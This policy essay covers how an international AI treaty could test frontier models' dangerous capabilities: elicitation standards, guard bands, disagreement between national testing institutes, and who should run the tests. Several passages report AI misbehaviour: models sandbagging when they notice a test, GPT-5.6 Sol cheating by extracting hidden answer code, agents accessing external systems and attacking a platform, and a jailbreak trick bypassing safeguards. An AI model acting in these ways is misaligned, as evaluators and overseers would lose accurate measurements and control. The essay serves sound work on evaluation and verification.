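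Safeguards lower test scores because refusals count as failures. A hypothetical model that could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses to attempt half of them would score 30%, and a treaty with a 50% threshold would not cover it. Someone who stole the model and trained away the refusals would have a model that scores 60%.

A developer can easily switch off the filters around a model. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so testers need either a version of the model from before it was trained to refuse or permission to train the refusals away. The phrase "safeguards switched off" in the specimen clause should cover both filters and trained refusals.

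A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. It could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because the model would fail every attempt for the same reason.

### Who gains from a weak test

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle scores because they were embarrassingly low. Under a treaty that restricted high-scoring models, a company with similarly low scores would have no reason to investigate. It could use a generic harness and a modest token limit, both normal practice, and report the result truthfully. A government that wanted to keep a national champion or a military model outside the agreement would have the same incentive, and outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberately weak test from an ordinary one.

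Company policies do not rule this out. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they justify that their elicitation methods are thorough enough to match a real attacker's, five got 0%, although OpenAI got 90%. All twelve got 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers report. The scores are for written commitments, so a company may do better in practice than its policy requires.

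Researchers with nothing to hide also often test models weaker than the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models, comparing the models on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, more than the 7.9 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers do not say when the tests took place, so the audit often relied on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the typical gap was only 3.52 points.

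The gap mostly shows that academics use old or cheap models. On elicitation, the audit found that only 21% of full-text articles about reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change if the tests were rerun. Even so, a developer shouldn't be able to cite published failures, however many, as proof that its model is below a threshold.

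They also show how small weaknesses can compound. If nine features of a test each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, the test shows 63% of what the model can do. If each reduces it by 10%, the test shows 39%. In practice the losses interact, and a strong harness can make up for a weak prompt.

### What a treaty could require

The most direct remedy is a minimum elicitation standard in the technical annex. Before testers could record that a model lacks an ability, they would have to:

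1. run it in a common harness and in the best harness its developer has, and count the higher score;
2. switch off its safeguards and try further training on similar tasks;
3. make at least 59 attempts at each critical task, unless it succeeds earlier;
4. keep raising the token limit until the score stops rising;
5. report the score at every limit, along with the harness and settings.

The fourth requirement needs a definition of "stops rising". McFadyen and colleagues use a measure that would work in an annex:

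*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *B* is the token limit, *y* is the score in per cent and *g* is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counts as weak if *g* is below 1. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, *g* is about 10, and the testers would have to continue.

This rule could fail badly on a long task. A model that cannot finish The Last Ones with 10 or 20 million tokens scores zero at both limits, so testers would see no improvement and stop before reaching the 30 million tokens at which models began to succeed. The annex should apply the rule to the number of steps completed, which rises earlier. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers could use to judge whether a limit is high enough.

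Developers will treat any minimum standard for elicitation as all they have to do. The standard would also describe the methods known when the parties signed, and attackers can use newer ones. It would still prevent the simplest evasions and make national testers' results easier to compare.

The agreement needs a separate clause giving testers access to versions of the model without safeguards, because testers cannot create these versions without the developer's help. Governments will object that this is the most dangerous form of the model and the one they least want a foreign tester to handle. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors with deep access create security and privacy risks. But without this access, testers could only measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so a capability clause would in practice become a behavioural red line.

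The parties could also set the legal threshold below the level they consider dangerous. Stelling and colleagues support such safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Drafters can estimate the margin needed for computing time. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Its success rate rises 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings in tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If attackers might use four times as many tokens as the testers, the margin should be two doublings, or about 11 points. A treaty aimed at models that succeed half the time would then cover any model that scores 39% or more.

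No similar calculation exists for harnesses. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled a score, which would justify lowering a 50% threshold to about 17%. The increase from 5% to 100% in the Meta case would justify lowering it to 2.5%, and the treaty would then cover a great many harmless models. A margin can sensibly allow for differences that testers can estimate, such as spending, but it can't protect against an elicitation method that nobody has thought of.

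Paying outsiders is the best way to find such methods. Petrov and Volkov offered $7,500 in prizes for the first of their two competitions, and four of the seven AI agents that entered solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of all teams, most of which were human. A treaty body could offer larger prizes to anyone who got a model to score above a threshold after its developer had reported a score below it.

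A public prize might not attract the right people. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that specialise in AI hacking, and none of them accepted, though another such company entered uninvited. Public prizes are also unsuitable for weapons tasks, since the treaty body would be paying strangers to work out how to misuse a model without safeguards. It would need a small group of vetted teams for those tasks. Even if the teams found no dangerous capability, the parties would still not know whether the model had one.

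The last remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model falls short. The specimen clause already does this for biological weapons once a model reaches the screening score. This reverses the incentive to test weakly, because a developer that does so has not met the burden and its model stays covered.

It is hard to decide what would count as proof. Scher and Thiergart list "proof of sufficient capability elicitation" among the tools for verifying an AI agreement, which means showing that a test would be reliable even if the developer or the model were deliberately underperforming. They warn that this "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". If it is, a strict burden of proof would keep every such model covered permanently, and governments with large AI industries would be unlikely to sign.

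A workable treaty would have to accept less than proof that a model is below the threshold. It could presume this once independent testers have met the full elicitation standard, and cancel the presumption as soon as anyone demonstrates the ability in a repeatable test. Scher and Thiergart also suggest using national intelligence to check whether a country is running far more capable models than the ones it submitted. They expect this to work better for systems in wide economic use than for secret ones doing AI research or hacking.

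## Reconciling testers who get different results

Several testers can follow the same elicitation standard in good faith and still report different scores for the same model. A treaty needs a rule for turning those scores into one finding, and to write a sensible rule, drafters need to know how far apart the scores are likely to be. The best evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have reported on three joint exercises, which were meant to compare methods rather than to judge models.

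### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported initial scores of 89.9% from Singapore, 94.8% from the UK and 96.4% from the US. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US even used the same eight examples.

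The institutes then swapped code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. Either can make a model lose marks on a problem it could solve, because the software misreads the answer or cuts the model off before it reaches one. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

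Swapping logs worked well, but the institutes had a reason to look because one score stood out. They would have had little reason to search for a mistake that happened to bring Singapore's score into line with the others. Under a treaty, governments would look for bugs only in findings they disliked. The Network suggested that testers register their methods before they start and agree on how to report negative results. A treaty should also require every laboratory to open its logs to the others, even if its scores look normal.

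SQuAD2.0, another of the tests, asks questions about short passages, and some of the questions have no answer in the text. Its score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. This time the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much it would matter. The last column of the table applies an imagined treaty that covers any model scoring 80 or more. Nobody would base a weapons threshold on reading comprehension, but the arithmetic would be the same.

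| Institute | Prompt | Score | Stated error | Covered at 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 | ± 0.4 | No |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 | None given | No |
| US | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 | ± 0.3 | Yes |

The British score is below the threshold by about 17 times its stated error, and the American score is above it by nine times its stated error. Each institute would be practically certain of its verdict, yet the verdicts contradict each other. The scores differ by 9.4 points, more than twenty times either stated error.

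The stated errors are so small because they seem to account only for chance in the choice of questions. SQuAD2.0's public question set has nearly 12,000 questions, and chance would produce an error of about 0.3 to 0.4 points with that many. More questions would shrink the error further without bringing the institutes' results closer together. If a treaty required each laboratory to report its result "with 95% confidence", the reported results would therefore still be incompatible, despite their small stated errors.

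### Decision rules and guard bands

A decision rule sets in advance how testers turn an uncertain score into "covered" or "not covered". Under the simplest rule, testers compare the score with the threshold and ignore error. A guard band is a margin between the threshold and the cut-off that allows for error, and drafters have to choose whether the cut-off sits above or below the threshold.

The spread between the institutes gives a rough size for the band. Their scores average 77.8, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is

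*s* = √{[(73.3 − 77.8)² + (77.5 − 77.8)² + (82.7 − 77.8)²] / 2} ≈ 4.7

If laboratories' scores are normally distributed, a band extending 7.7 points (1.645 × 4.7) on each side of the threshold leaves a 5% chance that a model exactly at the threshold will score above the band and a 5% chance that it will score below it. The next table applies such a band to the hypothetical threshold of 80. Its last two columns show how often a single laboratory would reach the wrong verdict on two hypothetical models. One averages 76 across many laboratories, which puts it outside the treaty, and the other averages 84, which puts it inside.

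| Rule | Cut-off | UK | Singapore | US | Model at 76 wrongly covered | Model at 84 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 80 | No | No | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Band above the threshold | 87.7 | No | No | No | Under 1% | 78% |
| Band below the threshold | 72.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 78% | Under 1% |

A guard band makes the three institutes agree, but which models they agree to restrict depends on whether the band lies above or below the threshold. A band above the threshold often lets dangerous models escape restrictions, and those models might harm people. If the band is below, developers face delayed releases and extra testing for models that should have been unrestricted. The American seismologists who under-corrected their estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had in effect put a guard band below the 150-kiloton limit without the Soviet government's agreement.

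For a treaty about weapons of mass destruction, the band should lie below the threshold, because a developer can recover from a delay. The parties could soften this by requiring only a retest for scores inside the band and keeping the heavier restrictions for scores above the threshold.

Three laboratories are too few to fix the size of the band. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 30 points, so the right band could be from 4 to 49 points. A 4-point band below the threshold would put the cut-off at 76, and the British result would again clear the model. A 49-point band above the threshold would require a score of 129, which is impossible on a 100-point test. If all ten members of the Network tested the model and found the same scatter, the band would narrow to a usable range of about 5 to 14 points, though the British result could still fall on either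 side of the cut-off.

The calculation also assumes that the three institutes were a random sample of laboratories using the same method, but they varied their prompts on purpose, so much of the 4.7 points comes from those differences. Differences in method had a large effect on GSM8K, where the same formula gives a band of 5.6 points from the institutes' first scores and 1.4 points from the corrected ones. Agreeing on the details of a test is a much better way to get consistent verdicts than setting a wide guard band, and proficiency testing could later supply a more accurate figure for the scatter that remains.

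### Why not take the average?

The three SQuAD scores average 77.8, which would leave the model uncovered, as would a two-to-one majority vote. Either method would be a mistake in a capability clause, because the American institute's score of 82.7 shows what the model can do, even though testers elsewhere, using weaker prompts, got lower scores. Similarly, if one of three laboratories got a model to design a nerve agent, the other two laboratories' failures would not be reassuring.

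Taking the highest score also has a problem, because a high score becomes more likely as more laboratories test the model. With the scatter above, the model that laboratories score at 76 on average has a 20% chance of reaching 80 in any one laboratory. The chance that at least one laboratory reports 80 or more is 48% with three laboratories and 89% with ten. Some of those high scores would come from better elicitation and should count, while others would come from luck or software faults.

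The parties could check whether a high score came from a better prompt or from luck or faulty code by requiring a second laboratory to reproduce it, using the first laboratory's code and settings on new questions. A better prompt would still work in the second laboratory, but a lucky run probably would not recur. Faulty code could inflate the score again, so the second laboratory would also have to read the transcripts. Under this rule, laboratories with lower scores could not outvote the one with the high score, but they would get a fair chance to show that its result was wrong.

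### Disagreement over marking

Laboratories can run a model in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether it succeeded. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes encountered this problem in its second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, when it tried to compare answers across languages. Members put questions on subjects such as privacy and crime to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Another AI model marked the answers, and people then checked the marking. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) records that these reviewers found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also interpreted the marking guide differently, even within a single language.

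For the hacking tests in the same exercise, members agreed on prompts and software in advance, which saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. The UK then ran both tests itself. One of them, from France, had 13,000 prompts, and the UK repeated it ten times. Having one institute run a test prevents disagreement between laboratories, but it doesn't show how much they would have disagreed. States that don't trust each other's laboratories would need to measure that.

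The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of nine of the Network's ten members, all except the United States. In the half of the exercise led by Singapore, testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. The testers measured safe behaviour rather than capability, but marking a capability test would raise much the same problems.

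Two other models judged each agent's whole record of reasoning and actions, and people judged the same records separately. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. One task was to move money from stolen accounts, and both judge models classed it as harmless. In other cases, the agent began a malicious task, then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judge models passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

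A judge that disagrees with people on 30% of tasks can shift a score by up to 30 points if all its errors go the same way, or not at all if they cancel out. The two judges in this exercise were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so a fixed correction for leniency would have made the Mandarin results worse.

People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent can safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions task by task before testing begins, and a treaty annex could do the same. The researchers also ran each combination of model and language only once. With 156 tasks, chance alone gives a score near 46%, the larger model's average, a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

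The other half of the exercise, led by the UK, varied the test conditions for two openly available models on hacking challenges. Most changes made little difference. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of only one model. The choice of test mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, than on the easier Intercode.

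Extra computing time did not help either. Both models stopped improving before 1 million tokens, whereas AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The most likely explanation is that weak models waste the extra tokens. One of the two models used its whole allowance on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and doubling the allowance hardly raised its score. If drafters base a token limit on exercises with weak models, it could be far too low for the strong models a treaty is meant to cover.

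Seah and colleagues also show that a model's score can depend heavily on how testers combine repeated attempts. One model solved 45 of Intercode's 79 challenges in some but not all of its ten attempts. Those 45 count as solved if one success is enough but not if the model has to succeed every time, so its score is 57 percentage points lower under the stricter rule. A hacking threshold should count a single success as enough, since attackers can retry.

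### One model, three time horizons

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, found an even larger gap between its own results. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of attempts (METR, 2026).

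The model had often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
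| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a treaty covered models with a time horizon of 50 hours or more, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall outside it under the first method, with the whole interval below the threshold, but would be covered under the other two. A guard band based on differences between laboratories would not resolve this disagreement, because only one laboratory did the testing.

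METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a model can do honest software work. It makes less sense under a treaty, because a model that breaks into the test's hidden files has shown some of the skill that a hacking clause is meant to cover. It also means that a developer that wants a low score benefits when its model cheats. But counting every cheat as a success would credit a model with weeks of work it never did.

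The best solution is to repair the loophole and run the task again. Until testers do, the parties could treat a model as covered if any of the three scoring methods puts it above the threshold. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the annex would have to specify these too.

### What the Network has agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions that the Network's members set out in February 2026. Members agree, for example, that evaluators should state their aim before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and report uncertainty. They also agree that evaluators may test a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the aim.

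The three institutes in the SQuAD test could have followed all of this sensible advice and still reached opposite verdicts. The American institute could say it was measuring best performance, and the British one that it was measuring ordinary use. A treaty has to specify which of these to measure, and a capability clause should specify best performance.

Members had not settled whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. This would matter in a treaty too, because without a risk model, testers can agree on a score and still disagree about whether it indicates danger.

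The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It distinguishes between how testers get answers from a model and how they mark those answers. Marking should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A treaty could usefully make the same distinction. The document also tells evaluators to refine their prompts on one set of questions and take the reported score from another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the final test.

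It leaves out much of what a treaty would need. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it contains no decision rule. It also does not cover uplift studies, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications. Uplift studies and agent tests are the main ways to test for weapons help and self-replication. The Network says it will turn to agents next.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a companion paper from the French institute on testing with limited resources. It advises evaluators to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision. A treaty body should likewise write its decision rule before it chooses its tests.

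### Chinese and American evaluations

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not among them, so it will have had no part in writing any common method they develop. The July document also builds on an American draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the US government's AI testing body and succeeded the institute that took part in the 2024 pilot.

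It is unclear which Chinese body would take part in a joint exercise. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), leading Chinese institutions launched a China AI Safety & Development Association at the 2025 Paris summit as the country's counterpart to foreign institutes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected a new international organisation, WAIO, to take over that role. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, runs its own tests. Its *AI Safety in China* newsletter reports that in July 2026 the group launched the second version of a platform for monitoring the risks of leading models, and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

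CAISI has published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they raise different problems. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that the Chinese models were behind on performance, cost and security. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate "CCP narratives" (those of the Chinese Communist Party) four times as often as the American models did. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A rival government could reasonably doubt that CAISI would be a neutral judge, even if every number was right.

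The dispute over the second evaluation is mostly about method. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results put the model level with those released only about two months earlier. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the gap.

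The two sides had mainly chosen different tests. In CAISI's testing, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, and developers cannot train a model on unpublished questions. Both are good reasons to give CAISI's results more weight. But CAISI also chose how to combine the results. It gave each of five subjects equal weight, so a single test of abstract reasoning counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

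A dispute is about priorities rather than method if it would continue after the testers swapped logs and reran each other's code. The GSM8K dispute did not continue. The dispute over DeepSeek V4 would probably narrow to which tests belong on the list, which negotiators can bargain over. But Chinese testers could reproduce the count of "CCP narratives" exactly and still deny that it measures a danger.

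China has political priorities of its own. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content in an earlier version of the country's main guidance on AI risks. TC260, the standards committee that writes the guidance, released a new version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), lists models that produce illegal information as a risk, along with export controls, which it says "individual countries" use to cut off supplies of chips and software. The United States is unlikely to agree that its own export policy is an AI safety risk.

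On the dangers a treaty would most likely cover, the framework is much closer to Western concerns. It warns of AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own and of models that deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. It also describes models that lower their performance after noticing a test, and models that break out of a test environment to improve their scores. Chinese and American testers would therefore worry about many of the same faults in a test. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

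TC260 grades risk by where and how widely people use a system, as well as by how intelligent it is, so it might grade a dangerous model that never left its developer's laboratory lower than its capabilities alone would suggest. A capability clause would cover that model. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules also apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. He describes the TC260 framework as guidance that gives outside evaluators no enforceable right of access during training.

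The two governments also worry about each other's models. In September 2026 China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten his country's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. CNA reported that when American executives called that month for slower development, the state newspaper China Daily replied that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". The foreign ministry said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the ministry wants the United Nations to play the main role. China would probably raise similar objections to a testing method that the Network had completed without China's involvement.

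A treaty could leave political content and trade policy out of its list of capabilities and start with hacking and deception of evaluators, which both sides already describe as dangers. A first US-Chinese exercise of the kind the 1988 nuclear experiment suggests could test two open models, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Testers from both countries would register their methods and decision rule beforehand, then exchange logs whether or not their scores agreed. The exercise would give both sides a first measurement of how much their laboratories' results differ, but it would not show how either side would behave when a finding threatened its own best model.

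## Deciding who runs the tests

Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 or gpt-oss, so rival governments can test them without asking permission. The models that treaty negotiators would most want to cover are often closed, with weights that stay on machines the developer controls. To test one, an outside laboratory needs the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to give access.

A treaty could leave testing to the developer or its home government. It could also let another party's experts watch or repeat the tests, or create an international body to run them.

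| Who tests | Access | Skill | Independence | Security | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | High | None | The model stays where it is | Low, unless the news is bad |
| The home state's institute | Depends on contracts or law | High in a few states | Some from the developer, little from the government | Good | Low |
| Another party's experts | Whatever the host allows | High in a few states | High | Visitors could leak or copy | Fair, if both sides admit visitors |
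| An international body | Whatever the treaty grants | Has to be built | High on paper | One body handles everyone's models | High in principle |

### The developer's own word

A developer knows its model best. It can test the model with the safeguards off, start during training and keep the weights in-house. It may also report bad news, which it has little reason to invent. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its own framework.

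A "below the threshold" result deserves much less trust, because a weak test can produce it even when the model is capable. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. Anthropic had at least written down its reasoning and let an outsider criticise it. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety evaluation results with any of their releases over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

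The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. A treaty can still make good use of self-reporting by treating a model as covered from the day its developer declares it covered, and by requiring checks on any declaration that a model is not covered.

### The home state's institute

The US government's testing body, CAISI, has access to domestic developers' models that few governments would give a foreign tester. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI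 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

A developer could decline to renew one of these agreements. In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later it still had not released the text, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A foreign government would find it hard to rely on a test whose rules it cannot read.

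Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API (a connection that lets outside software query the model) or by other means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts.

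But few leading developers are based in Europe. The Commission has power over American and Chinese companies because it controls a market they want to sell in, which makes it the closest existing example of a foreign government with a right to test. A developer can avoid the tests by keeping a model off the European market, and a military model would never be on that market.

A home institute's independence also depends on its government. CAISI has been renamed CAISSI, which includes "Super Intelligence" in its name. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter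 or mute its findings to suit the industry. Beijing could reject a convenient result even without proof of interference.

CAISSI is also short of money. AP gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* gives $15 million, against nearly $90 million for the UK. It also reports that American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. Split equally among 59 models, CAISSI's budget would provide between $170,000 and $250,000 for each model. Running AISI's main hacking suite with the 59 attempts per task that the elicitation standard requires would cost about $42,000 of that, before paying staff or recruiting anyone for a laboratory trial.

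The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes how a shortage like this can make a legal duty ineffective. Under the American proposal it examines, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore hold back only as many models as CAISI could evaluate in time. A government that wanted its companies to avoid such a test could keep the institute too small to meet its deadlines.

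China would first have to decide which body runs the tests. Delo describes an oversight system divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others, with no specialised central authority for AI safety. Some of these agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's leading models.

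### Outsiders inside the laboratory

The third arrangement brings outsiders to the model. No government has agreed to admit a rival's experts in this way, but American companies have begun a domestic version. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that the evaluators would have continuing access to the training process and that checkpoints would activate when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but outside evaluators have no comparable right.

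OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the proposal the same day. The two companies have since given outsiders quite different terms.

Anthropic went further, and by 15 October had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

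Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the weapons chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has named Accenture as another evaluator and pays directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against significant commercial ties of this kind. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and tokens from developers.

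OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they may interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

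In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed. OpenAI says the work supports the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment that it signed in September.

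These assessments mostly concern whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Apollo, for example, will look for signs that models covertly resist their developers' control. The assessments are therefore a much better precedent for giving outsiders access than for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Access also seems to be of little use without enough time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a colleague from another organisation investigated on site for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. Inspectors with a treaty right to enter for only two days would have learned very little.

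The most useful term to copy from Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is the evaluator's right to say what it was not shown. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so OpenAI can withhold information but can't hide that it has done so.

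A treaty would replace METR with foreign experts, such as Chinese experts in California and American experts in Hangzhou. At best, each side would see how the other conducts its tests, without either handing over model weights. Observers can check the settings and read the transcripts, though they may miss a poorly chosen prompt that breaks no rule. Experts who repeat the test with their own harness might get a higher score, which would show that the host's elicitation was weak.

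Repeating a test is also harder to accept, because the visitors must ask the model thousands of questions. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of using output from American models to train their own. Lim and Kok report that China rejected the accusation as "groundless". Visitors who left with all the model's answers would have some of the same kind of material. The answers would therefore have to stay on the host's machines, where both sides could read them.

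### An international body

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, from MIRI, assigns testing to an international technical body. Under Article XIII, the body would test models at its own facilities or at monitored sites and share only summaries of the results with the parties. Scher and colleagues would place the agreement under an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, because no agreement would work without them.

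One advantage of this is that a single set of testers could apply the same method to everyone's models. Neither government would have to accept the other's institute as a judge, and states without a testing institute would get the same summary as the great powers.

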